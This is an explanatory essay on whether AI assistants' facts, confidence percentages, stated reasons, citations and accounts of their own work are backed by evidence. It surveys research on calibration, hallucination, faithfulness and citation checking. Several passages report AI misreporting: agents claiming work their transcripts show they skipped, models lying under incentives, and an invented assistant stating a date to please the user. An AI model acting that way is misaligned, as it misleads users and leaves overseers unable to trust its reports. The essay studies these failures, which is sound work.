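# Whether AI systems' confident claims and stated reasons are supported by adequate evidence

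## What would count as adequate support for what an AI system says?

A language model is a neural network, trained on a large body of text, that produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them about leases, symptoms, taxes and software, and the answers often include a fact, a source, a reason and an account of the work the assistant did. These parts need different kinds of evidence, so good evidence for one may not support another.

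An invented example shows how different they are. A tenant gives an assistant access to the web and to a folder of twelve lease files, and asks when she has to give notice. It answers:

> Notice is due by 31 March. I am 95% sure, and the linked guidance page gives the same date. I read all twelve files. I chose this date because clause 8 overrides a later letter, though I felt some doubt about the letter.

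### The six statements in the answer

Whether notice is due by 31 March depends on the lease, any later document that validly changed it, and the law where the building is. These sources either support the date or don't, regardless of what the assistant did.

No document in the folder can support "95% sure" in that way. The figure implies that the assistant is right about 95% of the time when it expresses this much confidence, so the evidence for it is a record of past accuracy. Someone would have to collect the lease questions on which the assistant said it was 95% sure and check whether about 95 in every 100 of its answers were right. One wrong date would not refute the figure, since answers given with well-founded 95% confidence are still wrong about one time in twenty.

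The citation is easier to check. The tenant can look up the guidance page to see whether it exists and gives this deadline for her kind of lease. This verifies the citation but not the deadline itself, because guidance can be out of date and leases can differ from it.

When an AI system says "I read all twelve files", it is making a claim about its own conduct, which can be checked against a record of what it did. An assistant that opens files and searches the web is an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, and the software around it can keep a transcript of every tool call and its result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. This test does not require guessing the agent's intent, and it ignores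 whether the delivered work is correct. An assistant that opened only nine of the twelve files but said it read them all has overclaimed, even if it found the right date. The transcript still has to be read with some care, because the paper counts a file as touched once a single line unique to that file has appeared in a tool result. Under this deliberately lenient rule, an agent can touch a lease without ever seeing clause 8.

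The stated reason contains a legal claim, that clause 8 overrides the letter, and a causal claim, that this consideration produced the answer. A lawyer could confirm the legal claim from the lease and learn nothing about the causal one, since the assistant might have copied the date from a heading in another file and found clause 8 afterwards. Deleting clause 8 from the folder and asking again would begin to test the causal claim. Many models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer, and clause 8 may well appear there. But the same model wrote that text too, and only experiments can show whether the answer depended on the chain of thought.

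The remaining claim, doubt about the letter, concerns an internal state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) treats remarks like "I'm uncertain" as a separate kind of self-explanation from accounts of reasoning. It proposes trusting them only if they stay the same when the surrounding wording changes but the system's functional state does not. If "doubt" means that the model gave some probability to another date, researchers can compare the remark with the model's internal probabilities. If it means a feeling, there is no agreed way to measure it. In either case, the state has to cause the remark, which it does not if the model adds "I felt some doubt" out of habit whenever two documents conflict.

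### Why a guess can look like a finding

Because of how language models are trained, an unsupported date can appear in the same words as a supported one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of language in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce false statements.

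Pretraining teaches some things much better than others. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so models rarely misspell. The birthday of an obscure person follows no pattern, and a model that has not seen it can only produce something of the right form. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by comparing the writing of statements with an easier task, that of sorting valid statements from plausible errors. They build the sorter from the model itself: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

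error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Where there is no pattern to learn, the sorting error can approach one half, and the error rate can then approach one. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

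The bound applies to models before post-training, which could in principle teach them to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply had the same form as a known date, so the form didn't show whether the date had any support.

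### True, supported, honest, calibrated, faithful, plausible

A statement is true when things are as it describes them, and supported when evidence makes it likely to be true. It is honest when it matches what the speaker believes.

Honesty is hard to assess because it requires a belief to compare the statement with. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as its belief. It then asks again in a setting that gives the model an incentive to say something else. It counts the statement as a lie if it differs from the belief and the model means the receiver to accept it. It assesses accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model can honestly state a false belief or lie despite having a true one. This is only a working definition of belief, and whether a language model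 believes anything in a fuller sense is disputed.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly separates dishonesty from incompetence, but warns that honesty lacks an operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) instead defines honesty as the ability to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate. By that definition, an assistant that sincerely misreads the lease falls short of honesty. The tenant still needs to distinguish error from dishonesty, because better documents may help a misinformed assistant, but a dishonest one can misreport them.

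A speaker is calibrated over a series of answers when the share of right answers at each level of confidence matches that level. The other two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, apply to explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of both. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because legal consequences then depend on a process that did not take place.

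An explanation can be useful without being faithful, that is, without accurately describing how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though nothing highlighted played any part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because a person who rates an explanation is rating its plausibility. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes.

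*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" to self-explanations, which are models' accounts of their own answers. A model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully describe how it went wrong. The paper adds that plausibility depends on the audience: a layperson may accept a diagnosis full of technical terms even though a doctor sees the flaw in it. Likewise, the clause 8 explanation might satisfy the tenant but not a property lawyer.

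For any two of the six properties, an assistant's answer or explanation can have one without the other. Each row below gives an example, with the property it has on the left and the one it lacks in the middle.

| Has | Lacks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| True | Supported | The assistant opens no file, guesses 31 March and is right. |
| True | Honest | It takes the deadline to be 30 April, writes 31 March to please the tenant, and 31 March happens to be right. |
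| True | Calibrated | This date is right, but only 60 in 100 of its "95% sure" answers are. |
| Faithful | True | It did rely on clause 8, and the date is wrong because clause 8 does not apply. |
| Plausible | True | The tenant finds the explanation convincing, and the deadline was in February. |
| Honest | Supported | It has settled on 31 March because many leases use that date, and reports it. |
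| Calibrated | Supported | It picks between two dates at random, writes "50% sure", and is right on half of such occasions. |
| Supported | Faithful | Clause 8 does fix the date, but the assistant copied it from the tenant's question. |
| Plausible | Supported | A smooth paragraph on "standard notice periods" defends a date that no document contains. |
| Honest | Calibrated | It reports the 95% confidence it has, and is right 60 times in 100. |
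| Honest | Faithful | It takes clause 8 to be its reason, when the tenant's wording had decided the matter. |
| Honest | Plausible | "I had nothing better to go on" is sincere and persuades nobody. |
| Calibrated | Faithful | Its confidence matches its accuracy, and it makes up its reasons afterwards. |
| Calibrated | Plausible | Its confidence matches its accuracy, and its explanations are gibberish. |
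| Faithful | Plausible | "You typed 31 March, so I wrote it" gives the real cause and a poor argument. |

### The system's support and the reader's support

Evidence always supports a claim for a particular party. For the assistant, philosophers would further distinguish having justification to believe something from justifiedly believing it, as Silva and Oliveira describe in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has good reasons for a belief but holds it out of wishful thinking. Similarly, an assistant with clause 8 in its input has good evidence for the date, but its answer may not be based on that evidence, and the answer may look the same either way.

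The tenant has not read the files. She has only the answer, whatever she can check, and whatever she knows about the assistant. Her support can still be stronger than the speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discuss schoolteachers who do not believe what they teach, or lack justification for it, but whose pupils arguably gain knowledge from them. Her support can also be weaker than the speaker's, because although the assistant may have read the lease perfectly, she has little to go on if she cannot tell its answer from one it made up.

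How much support the tenant needs depends partly on whether a speaker's word is a basic source of justification or derives its justification from perception, memory and inference, an old dispute set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The dispute matters less here because even those who let a hearer take a speaker's word by default make an exception when the hearer has grounds for suspicion, and the known tendency of models to guess is such a ground. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) goes further and holds that a language model leaves the reader no source to judge, only content and an engineered surface. That seems too strong, since a good record on lease questions or a transcript would be evidence about the source, if the tenant could get either.

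Fluent wording is not adequate support for a claim. Polished prose was once a rough sign of competence because it took education and effort, but a model can now produce it with almost no effort, whether or not it has evidence. In an early experiment, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so little of the models' own information about which answers were right reached the readers. In a further experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident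 but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Later studies found similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems retold texts about artificial sweeteners along a chain. Although retelling a text adds no evidence for it, readers rated the final versions as more credible than the originals, even when the original was full of hedges.

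Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a panel that showed readers how many of a text's claims had sources. Their 81 participants rated short texts on silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Without the panel, they rated fabricated texts 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference well within chance. With it, the ratings were 3.93 and 8.08. The comparison is rough because, without the panel, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, so the effects of topic and truth can't be separated in those ratings. The panel was also always right, since the researchers had set it by hand. When they ran an automatic version on 200 model answers, the density of retrieved evidence separated true answers from false ones no better than chance.

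## When a model says how sure it is, how often is it right?

The tenant may not be able to tell from a count of sources which answers are true, so she might turn to the assistant's own estimate, "95% sure". She would need to know the assistant's past accuracy and also how the figure was obtained, because different methods of getting a confidence estimate from a language model can give different figures for the same answer.

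### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. Researchers call this percentage verbalized confidence. The method takes one call and needs only the ordinary text interface, so it works on closed commercial models. But the model writes "95%" the same way it writes any other text, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the number reflects the model's chance of being right.

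A second way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can see how much probability each letter received. This requires the model's weights or a provider that releases the probabilities, which many don't. The researcher must also decide whether to count the probability given to tokens other than the answer letters. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "B", 0.1 to the other letters combined and 0.6 to words such as "The" that might open a sentence. Its confidence in B is 0.3 if we use the raw probability, and 0.75 if we divide by the total for the letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports both versions for five small models. The choice changed the measured calibration error by 0.149 on average,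 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.825 in the worst case.

Researchers can also show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is true, a method known as P(True). They need the same access as before to read the probability of the token "True", but only the model's text output if they ask for a number in a second call.

The last way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers match. If nine out of ten readings of the lease give 31 March, the confidence is 90%. This method needs only the model's text output, but ten samples take ten calls, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

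### How to score the percentages

All the usual measures need a batch of answers. The calibration gap, for example, is the average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. If an assistant gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A positive gap means overconfidence.

A plain average can hide errors, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the size of the gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

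ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.30. With real data the result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, take the stated confidence p, subtract 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better:

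Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 or 0. In the example, each right answer costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and the score is 0.33. Had the assistant said 60% each time, the right answers would have cost 0.16 each and the wrong ones 0.36, for a score of 0.24. No other single percentage does better on these ten answers. The Brier score is therefore called a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker gets the best expected score by stating the actual probability of being right.

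Saying 60% every time also brings the ECE down to zero, but it doesn't help the reader find the four wrong answers. An assistant that says 90% on the six right answers and 10% on the four wrong ones has an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Its ECE is 0.10, because the answers at 90% were all right and the answers at 10% were all wrong. So the assistant that picks out its own mistakes gets a worse ECE than the one that always says 60%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make the same point about constant confidence and also report AUROC, the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues applied to human readers. AUROC measures how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 as chance.

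### How well stated confidence does

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of the confidence percentages that large commercial models state. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter ask about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for a specific word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, each time giving their confidence as a percentage.

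Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875 on such questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of the fifteen models, 0.103, although newer models have since replaced them. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the scenes and the book questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

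The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these rankings don't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model at 82.7%, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so their comparison is weak evidence for the point ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The result from their human volunteer is more informative. With one minute per question and internet access, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but still scored 0.105. Someone with that accuracy who always said "70.5%" would score 0.208, so the volunteer halved that figure by being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Gemini scored 0.103, a little over a quarter below the 0.143 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy. This suggests the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling right answers from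 wrong ones, though one volunteer is weak evidence about humans in general.

The "unknowable" questions are also flawed. Several models guessed correctly far more than 25% of the time, so the answer options must have contained clues. The models' stated confidence was still mostly 25%, which counts as underconfidence.

Small models do much worse on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee studied models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their main results on confidence come from five models, tested with five wordings of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each, the five models were right between 16% and 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence in their token probabilities, so the models stated near-certainty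 while their probabilities were spread over several options.

The same models were not consistently overconfident in this way on easier tests, where their stated percentages were often about as accurate as the token probabilities and sometimes more accurate. This is partly because a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer looks well calibrated on any test where it gets 90% of the answers right.

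Some apparent overconfidence comes from marking errors, since a correct answer given at 95% confidence looks overconfident if it is marked wrong. In one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's set-ups, a program read only the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, replies began with words like "Let" or "Looking", and the program marked them wrong whatever they concluded. Measured accuracy fell by 72 to 88%, and almost all of the loss disappeared once the program looked for the final answer. Answer keys can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand every answer marked wrong on a standard trivia test. Of the 14 DeepSeek Flash answers marked wrong, four were correct but in an unexpected form, and one concerned a disputed fact.

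### What the stated number leaves out

Small models often contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly. They then fitted a probe to predict that rate from a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes on as the model processes text. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence percentage the model would state.

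Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space this large would also be nearly at right angles, so the result suggests that the stated percentage and the internal signal are largely unrelated. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, a related comparison gave −0.63, meaning that the activations that went with higher stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy.

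Miao and Ungar also changed the model's stated confidence by adding a "confidence" direction to its activations while it wrote. As they raised the setting from low to high, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 18% to 88%, though it had received no new evidence about any of the questions. When they instead set the stated number to match the first probe's estimate, calibration error fell four- to sevenfold. This correction requires access to the model's weights and questions with known answers to train the probe.

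*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in a still smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, tested on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance (0.5). A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens of the answer reached 0.701, and the best probe reached 0.837.

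None of these internal results come from a large commercial model, and the gap may be narrower there. Meyer and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 99 trivia questions, with these AUROC scores:

| Source of the confidence | Calls per question | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 1 | 0.956 | 0.937 |
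| Asking afterwards whether the answer is true | 2 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 4 | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stating a percentage in the same reply as the answer did no obvious harm here, unlike in Miao and Ungar's small models. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight, so a few different answers could change the order of the rows. Trivia is also easy for these models, and stated confidence has failed worst on hard questions.

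The wording of the request also affects how confident a model says it is. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once in a paraphrase and once as the probability of being wrong. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, the wording alone moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold. If a company showed customers only the answers above 80%, rephrasing the request would change which answers they saw.

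### Asking the same question again

Matching answers from the same model do not independently confirm one another, because a falsehood from its training can appear in all of them. In Meyer and colleagues' test, all three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

Cacioli reports a far better figure for repeated sampling, an AUROC of 0.999 with ten samples. That figure relies on counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. The tenant has no answer key and can only count how often her assistant says 31 March. If it gives the same wrong date ten times, that can look as certain to her as ten correct answers.

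For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same ordinary questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of them by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

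Other errors in Full Fact's tests would be hard to catch by asking the same question twice. Chatbots presented outdated rules as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. The tenant's assistant could make either mistake, since notice rules depend on where the building is and can change, and it could give her the same wrong date every time she asked.

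Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement, because at least one of the answers must be wrong. It occurs even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. Chance would produce much of that drop, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed about 89% of the time. Even so, a model that is right 97% of the time regularly fails on some version of a question it can answer.

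### The reward for guessing

Since the usual tests reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes "I don't know" the better answer below a chosen level of confidence. Call that level t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, and this is positive only when p is greater than t.

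If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points. At 60%, the expected score is 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0. Ordinary tests in effect set t to zero, so wrong answers lose no points. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold printed in the instructions, since a model can't adjust its caution to a hidden penalty.

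One test that penalizes errors is already widely used. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer is not penalized. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This implies that a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it. If so, the threshold t is 0.5, and a guess that is 55% likely to be right still raises the expected score.

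When the firm Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the comparison with 13 probably understates the progress. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which may beat 54, since it ranks first on the firm's broader Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

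The leaders reached their scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. If the index is right answers minus wrong ones, its score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. On the same assumption, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Given the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore give more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones.

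Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says in its headline that Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate, but by Artificial Analysis' own measure that is Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. A model can keep its hallucination rate low by declining to answer many questions. Argon's index score ranks no higher than third, which, with so few wrong answers, means that it got fewer than half the questions right.

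### Training a model to state better percentages

Abstaining is all or nothing, while a percentage can say more. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore made the stated confidence part of the reward in training. The model works through a problem, gives an answer, and then states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

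R = z − (c − z)²

which is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is highest when it states c = p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours both accuracy and calibration. This depends on the penalty's weight. If the penalty counted double, a model with a 30% chance of being right could expect 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, so it would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

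Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues then ran the method on Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering. Training brought the model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy (lower ECE), but its confidence became no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (no improvement in AUROC). Its confidence also barely responded to difficulty. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

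Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning only from the confidence numbers it happens to produce during training. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one reply in twenty, even though many of the replies were wrong. The researchers prove that how often a model produces a particular number limits how strongly training can change its use of that number. If a model outputs "40%" once in a thousand replies, training can hardly teach it when 40% is the right confidence.

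To address this, they first train the model on examples with a wide range of percentages. They sample 50 replies to each question and set a target for each reply halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own result. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 0.4, so right replies get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The targets still average 0.4. They then pick training examples so that low percentages appear as often as high ones. Across 16 sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, this first step improved calibration and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same.

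Cacioli got better results from Gemma 3 4B by training it on low confidence levels as well as high ones. The preregistered plan was to train the model on confidence levels taken from its own repeated samples, using only questions that it usually got right. Nearly all the training examples therefore had a confidence level of 95%, and the model became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong. When Cacioli added questions that the model usually got wrong, AUROC on new trivia questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. However, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and the model's stated confidence levels were now nearly all 5% or 95%. This second attempt was not part of the preregistered plan, so it needs repeating.

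### Why a good record may not cover a particular answer

Suppose the tenant learns that her assistant answered 100 lease questions at "95% sure" and got 95 right, which is perfect calibration. Suppose also that 90 of those leases were simple, and it got 89 of them right. The other ten involved a later letter that might have changed the terms, and it got only six of those right. Her lease comes with such a letter, so the accuracy rate that applies to her is closer to 60%. She can't see this from the overall figure, but if she knew it, she could lower her confidence to match.

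Dividing the record of past answers into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because each group has fewer answers and none matches her exact combination of lease, letter and local law. A percentage can help her decide how much to check an answer, but she would need the relevant clause to settle the date.

A model's past record can also be a poor guide when the questions change. Karmakar and Chatterjee's small models looked reasonably calibrated on the easier sets but were 60 points or more too confident on MMLU-Pro. Cacioli's retrained model reached 0.774 on trivia, the kind of question it had trained on, but only 0.616 on a test of academic subjects that was absent from its training. An assistant with an excellent record on last year's leases may keep stating 95% confidence after the law changes, and the problem will show up in its record only after enough tenants have received the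 wrong date.

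## Do the sources a model cites support what it says?

A record of past answers may not cover the tenant's own lease, but her assistant also linked a guidance page, which she can read to see whether it supports the answer. Researchers run the same check on thousands of citations, so they have to define it more precisely than a single reader needs to.

### How to check a citation

The first step in checking citations is to split the answer into claims. Suppose the assistant writes, "Notice must be in writing, and email counts", with one link at the end. The sentence makes two claims, and the linked page could support the first without mentioning email. Many researchers judge whole sentences instead. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this, and labels a sentence "supported" only if every part of it has support.

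The next step is to match each claim to its citation. A link at the end of a paragraph might cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that assigns such a link to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. In *CompareDR* (2026), a judge instead first decides whether the link's position indicates that the linked page is the source for the claim.

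The checker then opens the page and compares it with the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked whether a reader would accept the claim if it began "according to the cited page". If not, the reason matters, because a guidance page that gives 30 April is evidence against the assistant's date, while a page that doesn't mention deadlines is no evidence either way. *CompareDR* therefore has separate verdicts for contradiction and for too little material to tell.

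Two measures sum up the results. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have support from their citations. Here is a small example:

| Claim | Pages cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice is due by 31 March | A | A supports it |
| Notice must be in writing | A, B | A supports it, B does not |
| Email counts as writing | C | C does not mention email |
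| The landlord must reply within a week | none | no support |
| The deposit is due back in ten days | none | no support |

Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 2/4 = 50%. Two of the five claims have support, so recall is 2/5 = 40%. If the assistant dropped pages B and C, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 40%. Neither figure measures whether the claims are true, since the landlord may well have to reply within a week.

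Researchers also score partial support differently. Suppose a page confirms the "in writing" half of the assistant's sentence but not the half about email. Liu and colleagues count partial support toward precision only when several citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone, so this page adds nothing if it is the only citation. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give it half a point. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts it, because the test requires a page to support only some key points. Precision figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

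### Working links and unsupported claims

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check whether citations supported the answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Companies have since built deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

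Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents on questions drawn from a pool of 130. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. A program did the first check, and a language model did the other two. These are five of the 14 models, some of which have newer successors:

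| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

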